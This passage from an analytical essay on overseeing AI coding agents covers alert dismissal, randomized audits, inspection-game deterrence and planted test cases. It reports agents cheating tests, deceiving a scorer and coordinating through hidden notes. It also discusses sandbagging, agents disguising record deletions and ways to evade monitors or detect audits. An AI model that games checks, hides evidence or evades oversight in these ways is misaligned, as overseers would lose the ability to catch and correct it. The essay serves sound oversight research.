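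OpenAI thinks this may have contributed to the model's later behaviour. But the reward came from a check that failed to detect the cheating, and OpenAI doesn't describe any reviewers who were used to excusing it. To test whether such reviewers make an agent more likely to cheat, researchers could train two copies of an agent on the same tasks, one with reviewers who habitually excuse a certain shortcut and one with reviewers who don't, and compare how often each copy takes it.

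### What OpenAI has said since March

In March 2026, OpenAI said that its monitoring of internal coding agents had not yet detected any real-world sabotage, scheming or sandbagging. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) defines scheming as pretending to be aligned while secretly pursuing another agenda. OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had already found behaviour consistent with scheming in controlled tests, but such tests don't show how often it happens in ordinary work.

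OpenAI's later statements are less reassuring, though none includes a confirmed case of real-world scheming. On 20 July, the company reported that its long-running model had got around restrictions in ways that pre-deployment tests had missed. The company had paused access to the model and later restored it with better monitoring. In one case, the model told the user that it was working around a security scanner, which is misconduct but doesn't suggest a secret agenda.

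The attack on Hugging Face doesn't directly contradict the March statement either. The agents tried to deceive a scorer, but as far as the records show, they did so to pass their assigned tests. OpenAI also wasn't monitoring the agents' reasoning during those tests. The clean record in March covered different work, so it couldn't have shown what agents would do in an unmonitored test.

In September, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra had received about half as many flags for more serious misconduct as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. It also reported that Astra was less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning, so the drop in flags could reflect weaker detection rather than better behavior. If a monitor's detection rate fell from 80% to 40% while the agents behaved as before, the number of flags would also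 halve.

Astra also did better on separate tests of whether it respects security boundaries and stays within its task, which gives OpenAI other grounds for thinking that it really behaves better. But Apollo, quoted in the AI publication Transformer, warns that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests provide little evidence about Astra's alignment, because the model so often suspects it is being tested. Transformer also quotes OpenAI's admission that if Astra tried to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it". OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) now adds that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

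The share of misconduct that monitors miss in red-team tests depends heavily on how researchers produced the simulated misconduct, so these tests can't supply a single miss rate. Hall and Thompson, for example, found different results for reward hacking and sandbagging.

### Reasons for doubt

A sceptic could object that active use is risky for the agent, because each deliberate false alarm might start an investigation. If an agent needs 50 false alarms to create a habit of dismissal, and reviewers thoroughly investigate a random 2% of alerts, the chance of at least one thorough investigation is about 64%. OpenAI's experience supports this objection. The agents' heavy traffic led to one investigation, and unusual activity with stolen credentials led to another on 19 July, which uncovered the attack.

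The argument is much weaker against passive use, which requires no extra alerts. An agent may not need people to have much of a habit of dismissing alarms, since Anthropic's testers approved many dangerous commands from the start.

Many agents remember nothing from one session to the next, which would keep them from studying a reviewer for months or carrying out a long plan, but they can get around this by leaving notes, as agents did on the message board. OpenAI wiped the board when it rebuilt the software store in early July, and agents had built a new board by 8 July. According to OpenAI, these agents came from a model that had trained while the earlier board existed. Training may therefore have preserved the practice after the messages were gone, although OpenAI hasn't shown that this is why it came back.

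But notes are also evidence. METR could reconstruct much of the agents' collaboration because the agents had written so much down, and investigators have a long time to find the notes that a long plan depends on. Behaviour that training has built into the model doesn't leave this written record.

An agent's reasoning may also reveal what it intends. The agents in July often wrote plainly that they were cheating, and they seemed unconcerned that anyone might read it. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team to the early activity more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This strongly supports the sceptic's case, even though OpenAI already knew what to look for when it made the estimate.

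This may not stay true of newer models. OpenAI found that Astra can control its written reasoning better than Sol could, and can sometimes carry out sabotage that internal monitors miss. The undetected sabotage occurred mostly in tests where the model was instructed to evade monitoring, so it doesn't show how likely Astra is to do this otherwise. If training has merely preserved a bad habit, the reasoning may also contain no bad intention to find. The agent in the example would delete its records and describe this as tidying up, and its reviewers would describe it the same way.

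Finally, an independent monitor may flag actions that reviewers habitually excuse. OpenAI later ran its automatic review system on some transcripts from the incident and found that it would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. In the training example, reviewers excuse 95% of the deletions. If a second monitor caught 80% of those, the share of deletions caught would rise from 5% to 81%, and the behaviour would quickly die out.

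The sceptic is right about independent monitors, but a monitor that had learned from the same reviewers' verdicts might catch only 10% of what they excused. The combined catch rate would then be 14.5%, below the 17% needed to stop the deletions from spreading. Independent monitors can also be hard to find. GPT-5.6 Sol, which analysed the transcripts for METR, had taken part in the attack.

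## Do randomized audits take the cover away?

A randomized audit is a close examination of cases chosen at random, whether or not they raised an alert. It removes part of the cover that dismissal habits provide, because an adversary who sticks to what reviewers have stopped examining can still be caught. But the auditor has to recognise the misconduct, and a disguise that fools a reviewer may also fool an auditor.

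Audits can deter misconduct, catch it or measure how common it is, and these jobs need very different amounts of auditing. Examining 3,000 out of 100,000 sessions gives a decent estimate of how often agents cut corners, but it will probably miss a single act of sabotage.

### The inspection game

Game theorists study deterrence with a model called the inspection game, in which one side decides whether to misbehave and the other decides how often to look. Let g be what an agent gains from misconduct and q the share of cases that the organisation audits. An audit recognises misconduct with probability d. An agent whose misconduct comes to light loses the gain and also suffers a sanction s. On average, misconduct is then worth:

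(1 − qd) × g − qd × s

If honest work is worth zero, misconduct doesn't pay when:

qd ≥ g / (g + s)

With a gain of 1 and a sanction of 9, the chance of detection has to be at least 10%. If audits recognise only half of the misconduct they examine, the organisation must audit at least 20% of cases. Other values give very different answers:

| Chance that an audit recognises misconduct | Audit rate needed, no sanction | Audit rate needed, sanction of 9 | Audit rate needed, sanction of 99 |
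|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 10% | 1% |
| 50% | Impossible | 20% | 2% |
| 5% | Impossible | Impossible | 20% |

An agent that faces no sanction only forfeits what it gained, so cheating is worth a try unless detection is certain.

The bottom row shows the effect of a dismissal habit on an audit. In the earlier training example, reviewers excused 95% of deleted records as tidying up. If the same reviewers did the audits, d would be 5% for those deletions. With a sanction of 9, even auditing every case wouldn't deter such deletions.

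AI auditors do better than that. *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026) tested them on records of agents' actions. They caught about 62% to 63% of harmful runs, not counting cases where the auditing model refused to assess the material. The researchers had counted refusals as detections, and 14 of one version's 59 detections were based only on a refusal. At a 63% detection rate, the audit rate needed with a sanction of 9 is about 16%.

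False alarms weaken deterrence as well, because honest agents then suffer sanctions too. If an audit wrongly accuses an honest agent with probability F, the condition becomes:

q × [d × (g + s) − F × s] ≥ g

If F is 5%, the 20% audit rate rises to about 22%. An auditor who accused honest and dishonest agents equally often couldn't deter anyone, however harsh the sanction.

In the table, auditing 20% of cases with a sanction of 9 deters exactly as well as auditing 2% with a sanction of 99. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026), a theoretical paper about people who can either earn or fake a good score, similarly shows that different combinations of detection and penalty can have the same effect on behaviour. It also shows that these combinations can differ in how well off they leave everyone. A rare but severe penalty is particularly hard on the few honest people whom an auditor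 wrongly accuses.

The organisation also has to keep auditing after the audits stop finding anything. If a review costs $50, a miss costs $25,000, and an audit recognises misconduct in half of the bad cases it examines, then an audit pays for itself only if at least 1 case in 250 is bad. If the audits deter enough misconduct to push the share below that, they look like a waste of money. A sensible manager cuts back, and misconduct becomes worthwhile again. The whole organisation has then developed a dismissal habit. Deterrence therefore needs an audit rate that the organisation commits to in advance and doesn't lower because the last few hundred audits were clean.

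### When stronger audits lead to better hiding

So far d has been fixed, but an agent may be able to lower it by hiding what it did. Gans and Holden analysed this case mathematically. They start from the economist Becker's 1968 argument that inspections can be rare if the sanction is large enough. Sanctions on people are limited because nobody can pay a fine larger than their wealth. An AI agent's developer, however, writes the training objective and can make the penalty as large as they like.

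They found that rare random audits can deter every type of agent, including those with the most to gain, if three conditions hold. Evidence of the violation must survive the agent's attempts to hide it, the agent must be unable to learn in advance which cases the organisation will audit, and the developer must be able to impose a penalty greater than the loss of the task's reward.

More auditing can backfire if the evidence doesn't survive. In an invented example, the gain is still 1 and the sanction 9, and audits recognise 50% of open misconduct. If the agent gives up 0.5 to hide its tracks, audits recognise only 10%.

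| Audit rate | Value of open misconduct | Value of hidden misconduct | What the agent does | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5 | 0.4 | Misbehaves openly | 5% |
| 20% | 0 | 0.3 | Misbehaves and hides it | 2% |
| 50% | −1.5 | 0 | Gains nothing by misbehaving | – |

The 20% rate was enough to deter an agent that couldn't hide its violations. Here it leads the agent to hide them, and doubling the number of audits cuts the chance of detection by more than half. A manager who looked only at the number of violations found would think the extra audits had worked.

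If erasing the evidence completely reduced the agent's payoff by 0.5, hidden misconduct would still be worth 0.5, whatever the audit rate or sanction. Gans and Holden conclude that deterrence then has to come from other sources, such as better evidence, harder concealment or credit for stopping. In this example, an agent that earned 0.5 for honestly reporting that it couldn't do the task would gain nothing by cheating.

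Whether the agent can learn which cases will be audited matters just as much. Suppose it gains 1 from misbehaving when there is no audit, and can give up 0.3 to find out in advance whether its case will be audited. If it then misbehaves only when there is no audit, its expected gain is (1 − q) × 1 − 0.3, where q is the audit rate. This stays positive until the audit rate reaches 70%, however severe the sanction. Rare audits with severe sanctions, which seem to need the fewest resources, therefore also lose the most deterrence if the selection leaks.

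A large sanction also leaves an agent that has already broken the rules and expects the full penalty with no reason to stop or own up, but leniency would weaken deterrence for everyone else. A separate penalty for carrying on can help, as long as carrying on without leaving evidence is burdensome enough for the agent. Gans and Holden apply this reasoning to the Hugging Face incident. They think the sanction was too small and the agents had reason to study a scorer that the developer had set in advance, although the evidence of the main violation survived.

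### What does an AI agent have to lose?

For a tax cheat, s is the money lost, but what it stands for with an AI agent is much less obvious and differs between training and use.

During training, a sanction is a lower score, and training makes low-scoring behaviour rarer. This works even if the agent doesn't care about its score, just as the runs with disabled tests died out in the earlier example. Here g and s describe which behaviour training favours and needn't describe anything the agent wants.

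An agent working for a customer usually has no score to lose, but the company can stop the task, withdraw the agent's access, retrain the model or shut it down. A misaligned agent may want to avoid all of that because it would interfere with the agent's plans. Then s is the value that the agent puts on its future opportunities, which is low if it expects a newer model to replace it next month. And if a single act would achieve nearly everything the agent wanted, g might be 99 and s still only 9, so the chance of detection would have to be 92%.

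Gans and Holden acknowledge that a sanction that exists only on paper may not change how an agent ranks its options, and that an agent may give up nothing by hiding if it uses the developer's own computers to do so.

*Imperfect Recall and AI delegation*, an economics paper, assumes that the developer can't punish the AI system and instead hides whether a task is real or a test. A misaligned system may then misbehave in a test and be caught, or behave well in real work because the work might be a test. This depends on the system being unable to tell tests from real work, and newer models often suspect that they are being tested.

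An outside attacker who takes over someone else's agent is also hard to deter, because if an audit exposes the attack, the attacker loses access to that agent but can try another. Tracing the attacker would make s larger, but that is a job for investigators and the police.

Several large experiments have directly measured how far the prospect of an audit deters people, but none of the evidence here shows that it deters a deployed AI agent with aims of its own.

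### Taxpayers and road builders

Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011), in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, selected a representative sample of more than 40,000 Danish income tax filers. The tax authority thoroughly audited a random half and did not audit the other half. The next year, it sent randomly chosen people in both halves letters threatening an audit.

Both the earlier audits and the letters led people to declare more of the income they reported themselves. Neither affected income that employers and banks reported to the tax authority, because hardly anyone had been evading tax on it. Records that taxpayers couldn't alter did more to prevent evasion than the threat of an audit, and the equivalent for an AI agent would be a log that it can't write to.

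Audits had a more limited effect in Indonesia. In *Monitoring Corruption*, Olken (2007) studied 608 villages that were each about to build a road with public money. The government normally audited about 4% of such projects. Before building began, Olken told a randomly chosen group of the villages that auditors would certainly come and present their findings at a public meeting.

Olken also needed an estimate of the missing money that didn't rely on the auditors. Engineers dug samples out of the finished roads to estimate how much sand, rock and gravel the roads contained. Surveyors asked suppliers about prices and workers about wages. Olken built four short test roads to find out how much material normally disappears during honest building work.

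In villages with the normal audit rate, 27.7% of the reported spending on the main road materials and labour was missing, compared with 19.2% in villages that expected a guaranteed audit. (The drop ranged from about 5 to 9 percentage points across analyses.) Villages that had one audit during construction did no better than those whose only audit came after the engineers had taken their measurements. The threat of an audit therefore seems to have reduced the missing spending, since nobody in the second group had corrected anything by the time of the measurements.

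Almost a fifth of the money still disappeared when q was 100%. In the inspection game, low values of d and s could explain this, and both were low here. Auditors reported at least one problem in 90% of the villages, but these were mostly matters such as missing receipts, which fell far short of proof of theft. Prosecutions were rare, and for many officials the main sanction was embarrassment or losing the next election. Audits worked best where the village head faced an election within two years. Olken estimated that only about 6% of the money was missing in those villages.

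Some corruption may also have shifted to hiring. The auditors didn't check who got jobs on the project, and officials facing an audit gave more of those jobs to their relatives. This may have been another way to profit from the project, although they might also have trusted relatives to work harder.

Olken assigned the audits at random, but the villages knew for certain whether they would get one. The experiment is therefore better evidence on how much additional audits deter people than on the effect of keeping them guessing. J-PAL's *Combating Corruption in Community Development in Indonesia* also reports that many people considered the audit agency corrupt, so more trusted auditors might have had a larger effect.

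The experiment also suggests that adding more reviewers may not be enough. When Olken had hundreds of invitations to public meetings about the project handed out in some villages, attendance rose by about 40%. Missing wages fell substantially, but missing materials didn't change. Villagers had a personal reason to check wages, but each could leave checking the materials to someone else.

### The odds of catching a single act

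For an agent that doesn't fear sanctions, the question is whether an audit catches it. An organisation that audits 5% of cases and recognises 80% of the misconduct in them has a 4% chance of catching any one act (0.05 × 0.8). For n independent acts, the chance of catching at least one is:

1 − (1 − 0.04)ⁿ

| Acts of misconduct | Chance of catching at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4% |
| 20 | 56% |
| 74 | 95% |

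Routine corner-cutting therefore doesn't stay hidden for long. If an agent deletes records in 100 of its sessions, the audits have about a 98% chance of catching at least one deletion. But an adversary that strikes only once, after months of good behaviour, has a 96% chance of getting past the same audits.

The formula assumes that each audit gives an independent chance of recognising the misconduct. If all the acts use the same disguise and the auditor either always or never sees through it, 20 acts give a 51% chance of detection, and further acts can't raise that above 80%. If the auditor has a 5% chance of seeing through the disguise, the chance of detection can't exceed 5%, however long the misconduct goes on.

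Random audits are also an inefficient way to catch anything very rare. In the earlier example with ten bad sessions among 100,000, a 5% audit means examining 5,000 sessions, about as many as the monitor flagged. The audited sessions would contain half a bad session on average, while the flagged ones contained nearly all ten. An organisation that only wants to catch misconduct should spend its time on the alerts, unless an adversary has learned to avoid raising them or to get reviewers to dismiss them.

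A thorough investigation can cost far more than 15 minutes of a reviewer's time. Hall and Thompson report that METR's investigation of the July incident used roughly $400,000 worth of AI processing, or around $300 for each of about 1,300 transcripts. An ordinary session should cost much less to investigate, because those transcripts were unusually long and the total also covered the agents' shared messages. Even so, nobody can afford to investigate 5% of all sessions this thoroughly.

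### What a clean sample proves

Random selection works best for measurement, because a random sample doesn't depend on what anyone found suspicious. It can also put an upper limit on the amount of undetected misconduct.

The 3/n limit used earlier for false alarms applies here too, with n as the number of audited cases. If 0.1% of cases were bad, 3,000 random ones would all be clean only about 5% of the time. So an organisation that audits 3,000 random cases and finds nothing can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.1%, provided that its audits recognise every bad case. If they don't, the limit on the base rate b is looser:

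b ≤ 3 / (n × d)

The limit on the share of bad sessions is 0.2% if audits recognise half of the misconduct. If a dismissal habit lowers the recognition rate, d, to 5%, the limit rises to 2%, so an organisation with a flawless audit record could still have as many as 2,000 bad sessions in every 100,000.

Even the limit of 0.1% allows up to 100 bad sessions in 100,000, any of which could be serious. The limit also applies only to the period the sample came from, so a new version of the agent or a later attacker can make it obsolete.

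The audit must also remain a surprise. *Blindfold* (Zhu, Zuo and Sun, 2026) shows that random audits can underestimate misconduct if agents can tell before they act whether an audit is coming, and that auditing more cases doesn't rule this out.

Auditors may also get used to finding nothing, since randomly chosen cases contain even less misconduct than alerts do. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, someone who audits 20 cases a day will see a real one about every 500 working days. In the studies of rare targets, searchers and radiologists missed about 30% of the targets under much better conditions. Unless someone plants known cases among the audits, an organisation can't tell that d has fallen.

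### Checking the cases that reviewers dismissed

Random audits can correct reviewers' wrong verdicts and fill the gaps left by selective labels, provided they cover both dismissed alerts and sessions that raised no alert.

Dismissed alerts deserve a higher audit rate, because they are likely to contain more misconduct. The estimate stays unbiased if each audited case counts for all the cases it represents. A company that audits one in ten dismissed alerts, for instance, should count every real case it finds there as ten. Here is an invented month with 100,000 sessions:

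| | Sessions | Audited at random | Real cases found | Each one stands for | Estimated real cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts that reviewers confirmed | 50 | – | 50 | 1 | 50 |
| Alerts that reviewers dismissed | 4,950 | 495 | 5 | 10 | 50 |
| Sessions without an alert | 95,000 | 950 | 1 | 100 | 100 |

The company's records show 50 cases of misconduct, but the audits suggest there were about 200, so the monitor and the reviewers together caught only about a quarter of them. The two lower rows show that the monitor missed about half of all real cases and that reviewers dismissed about half of the real alerts they received.

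These estimates are rough, especially the one in the last row, which is based on a single case of misconduct. The true number there could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to more than 500. Auditing more of the sessions that raised no alert would narrow this range, but slowly, because misconduct is rare among them.

Audits also give the monitor better examples to learn from. In the earlier example, reviewers dismissed four real alerts in which the agent had claimed to be freeing disk space. If the company audited a random 10% of dismissed alerts, it would have a 34% chance of finding at least one of the four in a single month. If reviewers dismissed four such alerts every month, the chance of finding at least one would reach 92% after six months.

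It is much better to audit dismissed alerts before they become training data. Once the company has trained a new monitor on the mistaken verdicts, similar cases will be among tens of thousands of unflagged sessions, where a 1% audit has only about a 4% chance per month of finding at least one of four.

The auditor should judge each case without seeing the reviewer's verdict and should have access to facts outside the agent's records. Otherwise, the auditor may just repeat the reviewer's mistake with more confidence.

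An experiment on pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat shows what can happen when someone checks auditors' work. Industrial plants there had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions, and each plant chose and paid its own. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues found in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that the auditors reported only 7% of plants as exceeding the limit for particulates (fine particles in the air), when 59% actually exceeded it.

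3ie (2019), an organisation that supports evaluations of development programmes, reports that the researchers changed how a randomly chosen group of plants was audited. They assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent agencies repeated a random sample of the measurements, and in the second year auditors earned a bonus for accuracy. The auditors reported more truthfully and falsely cleared fewer plants, and the plants cut their pollution.

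The researchers changed several things at once, so the result can't be attributed to the random checks alone. The auditors also had a financial reason to report a clean result, which is a different problem from habituation. But reviewers of AI agents can have a milder version of that incentive if their employer complains about delays and never checks what they dismissed.

### When targeted checks beat random ones

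Random audits had a less encouraging result in a second Gujarat experiment, where compliance rose only slightly. For *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's environmental regulator to double the rate of inspections at some plants, and the extra visits had to be random. The sample was 960 plants, according to J-PAL's project summary of the same title.

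Duflo and colleagues attribute this to poor targeting of the random visits. When the regulator chose which plants to inspect, it concentrated on those it expected to be dirtiest. Some of these might receive ten inspections a year, while half of all plants received fewer than one. Using a simulation based on the experiment, the researchers estimate that inspections the regulator chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones would have. This estimate depends on their model of how plants and inspectors behave.

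In an earlier version of the study, Duflo and colleagues explain the difference by noting that the regulator imposed heavy costs almost only on extreme polluters, and random visits were less likely to reach one. They estimated that the average inspection in the group with extra random visits therefore cost plants about half as much as a normal one. In terms of the inspection game, most plants could expect a small s even if inspected.

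The regulator got these results despite having poor information about pollution. But an inspector's judgement is most valuable when the people under inspection can't exploit it. An adversary can exploit it by acting through whatever reviewers consider harmless, while a dirty plant can't easily make itself look clean.

Experiments on AI training also favour targeted audits. In *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on tasks with an automatic check that the models could cheat. In one set of programming problems, a model could write its own test function and have the grader run it. The researchers also had a reliable check, but it took more resources, so they could run it on only a third of the answers that passed the automatic one.

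At the start, about 24% of the programming model's answers were cheats. The researchers compared three ways of spending the audits over 40 rounds of training, with the same penalty for every cheat they caught:

| How they chose answers to audit | Cheating at the end of training |
|---|---|
| Problems where the fewest answers passed, first | Near zero |
| Problems in random order | 36% to 52% |
| Single answers at random | 46% to 56% |

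The targeted audits suppressed cheating within about ten rounds. They needed about half as many expensive checks because there were soon fewer suspicious passes to audit.

The failure of the random audits is roughly what the inspection game predicts. A passing answer scored 3.5 and an honest failure 0.5, so on a problem that the model couldn't solve, cheating gained 3 points. A cheat that the audit caught scored −2.5, which is 3 points worse than an honest failure. With g and s both equal to 3, the audit rate would have to be at least 50%, and it was 33%. (This is a simplification, since the training method compares each answer with others to the same problem.)

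Gans and Holden's theory implies that larger penalties should then make random audits work, and in a second task they did. The model had to combine given numbers to reach a target, and could cheat by changing the target. The researchers audited only 28% of passing answers but raised the penalty to compensate, and cheating fell. However, the model ended up 6 to 12 percentage points less accurate on new problems than it did with targeted audits. Rare, huge penalties seem to have made training more erratic.

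Li and colleagues' targeting rule worked without anyone judging which answers looked suspicious, so a habit of dismissing alarms can't distort it. If only one of 16 answers to a problem passes the cheap check, training rewards that answer especially strongly, so a cheat there does the most damage. However, they tested only models with three or four billion parameters, used a check they assumed to be reliable, and studied training rather than the supervision of agents at work.

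An organisation that supervises agents can combine both approaches. In the earlier example, a company gets 1,000 alerts a month, ten of them real. In the first month, nine of the ten real alerts involve data sent outside the company, but in the second an attacker makes all ten look like backup deletions. The company can properly examine 100 alerts a month, and we assume its reviewers recognise every real case they examine.

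| Which 100 alerts the company examines | Real cases found in the first month | Real cases found in the second month | Chance of finding at least one disguised case in the second month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data transfers first, then backups | 9 | 0.1 | about 10% |
| 50 random transfers and 50 random backups | 4.6 | 0.6 | 43% |
| 100 at random | 1 | 1 | 65% |

The counts of real cases are averages. In the first month, splitting the reviews finds only about half as many cases. In the second, it still misses most of the attack, but it gives the company a 43% chance of learning that its rule about backups has stopped working. If the attacker carries on, that chance rises to 82% within three months. Once the company finds a disguised case, it can move the rest of its reviews to backups.

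## What else keeps reviewers responding to real alerts?

Randomized audits find some of the misconduct that reviewers dismiss, but they don't change how reviewers treat the next alert. The right way to change that depends on why reviewers dismiss alerts. Planted cases help reviewers who miss misconduct because it is rare, fewer alerts help those who are tired, and more informative alerts help those who have stopped believing the alerts they get. None of these measures affects a written rule that drops alerts before anyone sees them.

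Vance and colleagues found that changing how alerts look can slow habituation. But the change gives reviewers no new reason to believe an unreliable alert.

### Fictional guns in real luggage

An airport screener may work for years without seeing a bomb. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, software that inserts a stored X-ray picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a passenger's bag. A screener who reports the weapon learns immediately that it was fake, and the software records how many of these images each screener catches. Under EU rules, screeners who catch too few must retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

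The projections expose screeners to threats more often and make it possible to measure how often screeners catch them, since real threats are too scarce for that. A company that supervises AI agents could likewise add invented records of misconduct to its reviewers' queue. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that missing a planted case could trigger a break, a change of task or retraining.

Planted threats have to look real, though. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated 600 projected images from a European airport. They judged that 34% either had a visible flaw, such as a weapon that seemed to pass through another object, or showed an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The figure was 65% for weapons projected onto loose items in a tray, but only 8% for those projected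 onto bags.

Screeners at that airport caught 88% of the projections. If they caught every one that looked fake, they caught only about 82% of the convincing ones. Riz à Porta and colleagues didn't test whether the projections help screeners find real weapons, so the best evidence on that comes from laboratory searches.

### Short bursts of frequent targets

In 2007, Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues tried concentrating the extra targets in short bursts, in a test described in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016). Volunteers searched 1,000 simulated luggage X-rays, only 2% of which contained a target, and got no feedback on their answers. Ten bursts of 40 more images each interrupted this search. Half the images in each burst contained a target, and during the bursts volunteers learned after every answer whether they were right.

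The bursts removed the low-prevalence effect, so volunteers no longer missed a larger share of rare targets than of frequent ones. But the volunteers also raised more false alarms, because they had become more willing to answer "threat" while their ability to recognise one stayed about the same.

To estimate what that would mean for alerts, suppose the invented reviewer whose d′ was 2 examines 1,000 alerts, ten of them real. Moving the decision criterion from 1 back to 0 would raise the real cases they catch from about 5 to about 8, and the harmless cases they call misconduct from about 20 to about 160. That is roughly 40 more false positives for each additional hit, which is worthwhile only if a miss is more than 40 times as bad as a false positive.

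Bursts seem to have worked better on professionals. Chen and Howe cite two later studies, of airport screeners and of laboratory staff who check for cervical cancer, in which bursts also improved sensitivity. Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* reports that the airport screeners stayed more accurate when threats became rare again. But according to Chen and Howe, the benefit wears off within a few dozen images, so an organisation would have to keep repeating the bursts. In the 2007 test, bursts made up 29% of all the images.

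*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) compared bursts with plants scattered through ordinary work. In the study, 102 students searched for a letter T among Ls, with a T in 10% of the ordinary images. Both methods helped students find more Ts, by about the same amount, and false alarms stayed below 2.2%. Scattered plants are more practical because they never take a reviewer off real work for long and can show when performance starts to slip.

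In a second experiment, students looked for either a T or an O. When all the plants contained the same letter, students got no better at finding the other. They improved somewhat at finding a letter even when it appeared in only a fifth of the plants. Reviewers who practise on planted data theft may therefore get no better at noticing sabotaged tests. This weakness matters more with an adversary, who would do best to choose a kind of misconduct that nobody has thought to plant.

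Becker and colleagues then tracked the eyes of 32 students to find out why planted targets improve detection. With these targets, detection rose from 68% to 76%. Students looked earlier at items that resembled the planted target they had seen most often, but they didn't look at more items before giving up. So a reviewer who sees many planted cases may search in better places without searching more thoroughly.

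Making people search more thoroughly has proved difficult. Becker and colleagues list several failed attempts, including a forced delay before people could answer and an eye tracker that showed them where they hadn't looked. An approval button that stays grey for ten seconds might therefore do little for a reviewer who doesn't expect to find anything. Asking people which item most resembled the target removed the low-prevalence effect, but it produced a suspect in every image. When researchers added a second question about whether the suspect was a target, the effect returned.

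*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) explains that the bursts gave people feedback only while targets were common, which led them to expect more targets afterwards. Feedback on routine cases can have the opposite effect, because it mostly confirms that there was nothing to find. An employer who tells reviewers about every correctly dismissed alert might make them more likely to dismiss the next one.

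Chen and Howe tested whether planted targets are a better use of time than a second reviewer. They compared having two people search each image with having one person search it and using the time saved for plants, which raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%. The plants changed how readily people reported a target, but neither of two experiments gave convincing evidence that they made people better at telling whether a target was present. Chen and Howe decided against recommending a clinical trial. In the first experiment, people also took longer to clear an image with plants in the mix, at 22.8 seconds compared with 13.5 without them.

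### Can reviewers or agents recognise the plants?

Planted alerts can work even when reviewers know about them. Chen and Howe told their volunteers about the plants and explained their purpose, and the criterion still shifted. But the planted targets in that experiment looked identical to the real ones. An invented record of an agent's misconduct contains many more details that could reveal it as fake, such as a project nobody has heard of. If reviewers learn to spot plants, their hit rate will look excellent even if they examine only the plants carefully and dismiss everything else.

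AI reviewers may be especially good at this, since newer models often suspect that they are being tested. Plants also won't make a model more alert if it judges each case in a fresh conversation, though they can still measure its performance. Becker and colleagues concluded that plants help people by making targets seem more common, and such a model doesn't remember earlier plants.

The agent under review is less likely to notice planted alerts if they appear only in a reviewers' queue it can't read. It can more easily notice tests that run in its own working environment, and if it behaves well only in those tests, it will look safer than it is.

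Plants can also lead reviewers to mistake real misconduct for a test. If a reviewer gets ten plants a day and one real case every 26 days, there are 260 plants for each real case, so the reviewer could reasonably assume that anything alarming is another test. Airports avoid this by telling screeners that a threat was fictional only after they have reported it. Reviewers of AI agents would likewise have to treat every case as real until they learn that it was a plant.

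### Fewer alerts

If tiredness is the problem, the obvious remedy is to ask reviewers for fewer decisions. Emre Turan modelled this in *Oversight Has a Capacity* (June 2026), using 125 actions that a coding agent might take. An automatic guard gives each action a risk score and escalates those above a threshold to a human reviewer. The reviewer's reliability r depends on the number of actions they have already reviewed, ℓ, and on their capacity, C:

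r = 1 − 0.02 × (ℓ − C) once ℓ exceeds C, but never less than 0.2

A reviewer with a capacity of 25 catches every dangerous action in the first 25 reviews. Their catch rate then falls by 2 percentage points with each further review, until it levels off at 20% from the 65th review on.

Escalating too little lets dangerous actions through unseen, while escalating too much wears out the reviewer. The best rate lies in between:

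| Reviewer's capacity | Best escalation rate | Dangerous actions that pass at the best rate | Dangerous actions that pass when the guard escalates everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Turan assumed this fatigue curve rather than measuring it in people. The main result depends on the curve, because escalating everything would be the safest policy if reviewers didn't tire. The formula also has no term for rest. If a short break restored a reviewer completely, one who took a break after every 25 actions would miss nothing.

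Turan acknowledges that the starting point is also too generous. Turan's fresh reviewer catches every dangerous command, whereas Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw, even early in a session. Of the 125 actions, 83 count as dangerous, a far higher share than reviewers would see in ordinary work, so the percentages in the table shouldn't be used as forecasts.

Even within the model, doubling the reviewer's capacity helps more than cutting alerts to the best escalation rate. At a capacity of 25, the best policy still sends the reviewer 80 actions, because the guard is too poor at telling which ones are dangerous. If the dangerous actions were spread evenly through the queue, one reviewer who saw all 125 actions would let through about 52% of the dangerous ones, while two reviewers who split the queue would let through about 23%.

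Escalating fewer actions does make it harder for an attacker to wear a reviewer out on purpose. Turan simulated an attacker who hides one malicious action among harmless ones. When the guard escalated 88% of harmless actions, 50 harmless actions gave the attack a 40% chance of success. When it escalated 26%, the attack had no chance until there were about 100 harmless actions, and its chance peaked at about 80% with around 250.

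But this simulation counts only malicious actions that a tired reviewer approves. The guard escalates fewer actions because its threshold is higher, and any action that scores below it runs without review. An attacker who can make a malicious action look routine doesn't need to tire the reviewer. Suppressing alerts therefore replaces an unpredictable gap in review, which depends on how tired the reviewer is, with a predictable one.

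People may also disagree about which alerts are unnecessary. Turan had an AI model label the 125 actions while playing three kinds of reviewer. The "pragmatic" reviewer labeled 87 safe, and the "cautious" one only 45. A company that removed the alerts for every action the pragmatic reviewer labeled safe would lose alerts for at least 42 actions that the cautious one did not.

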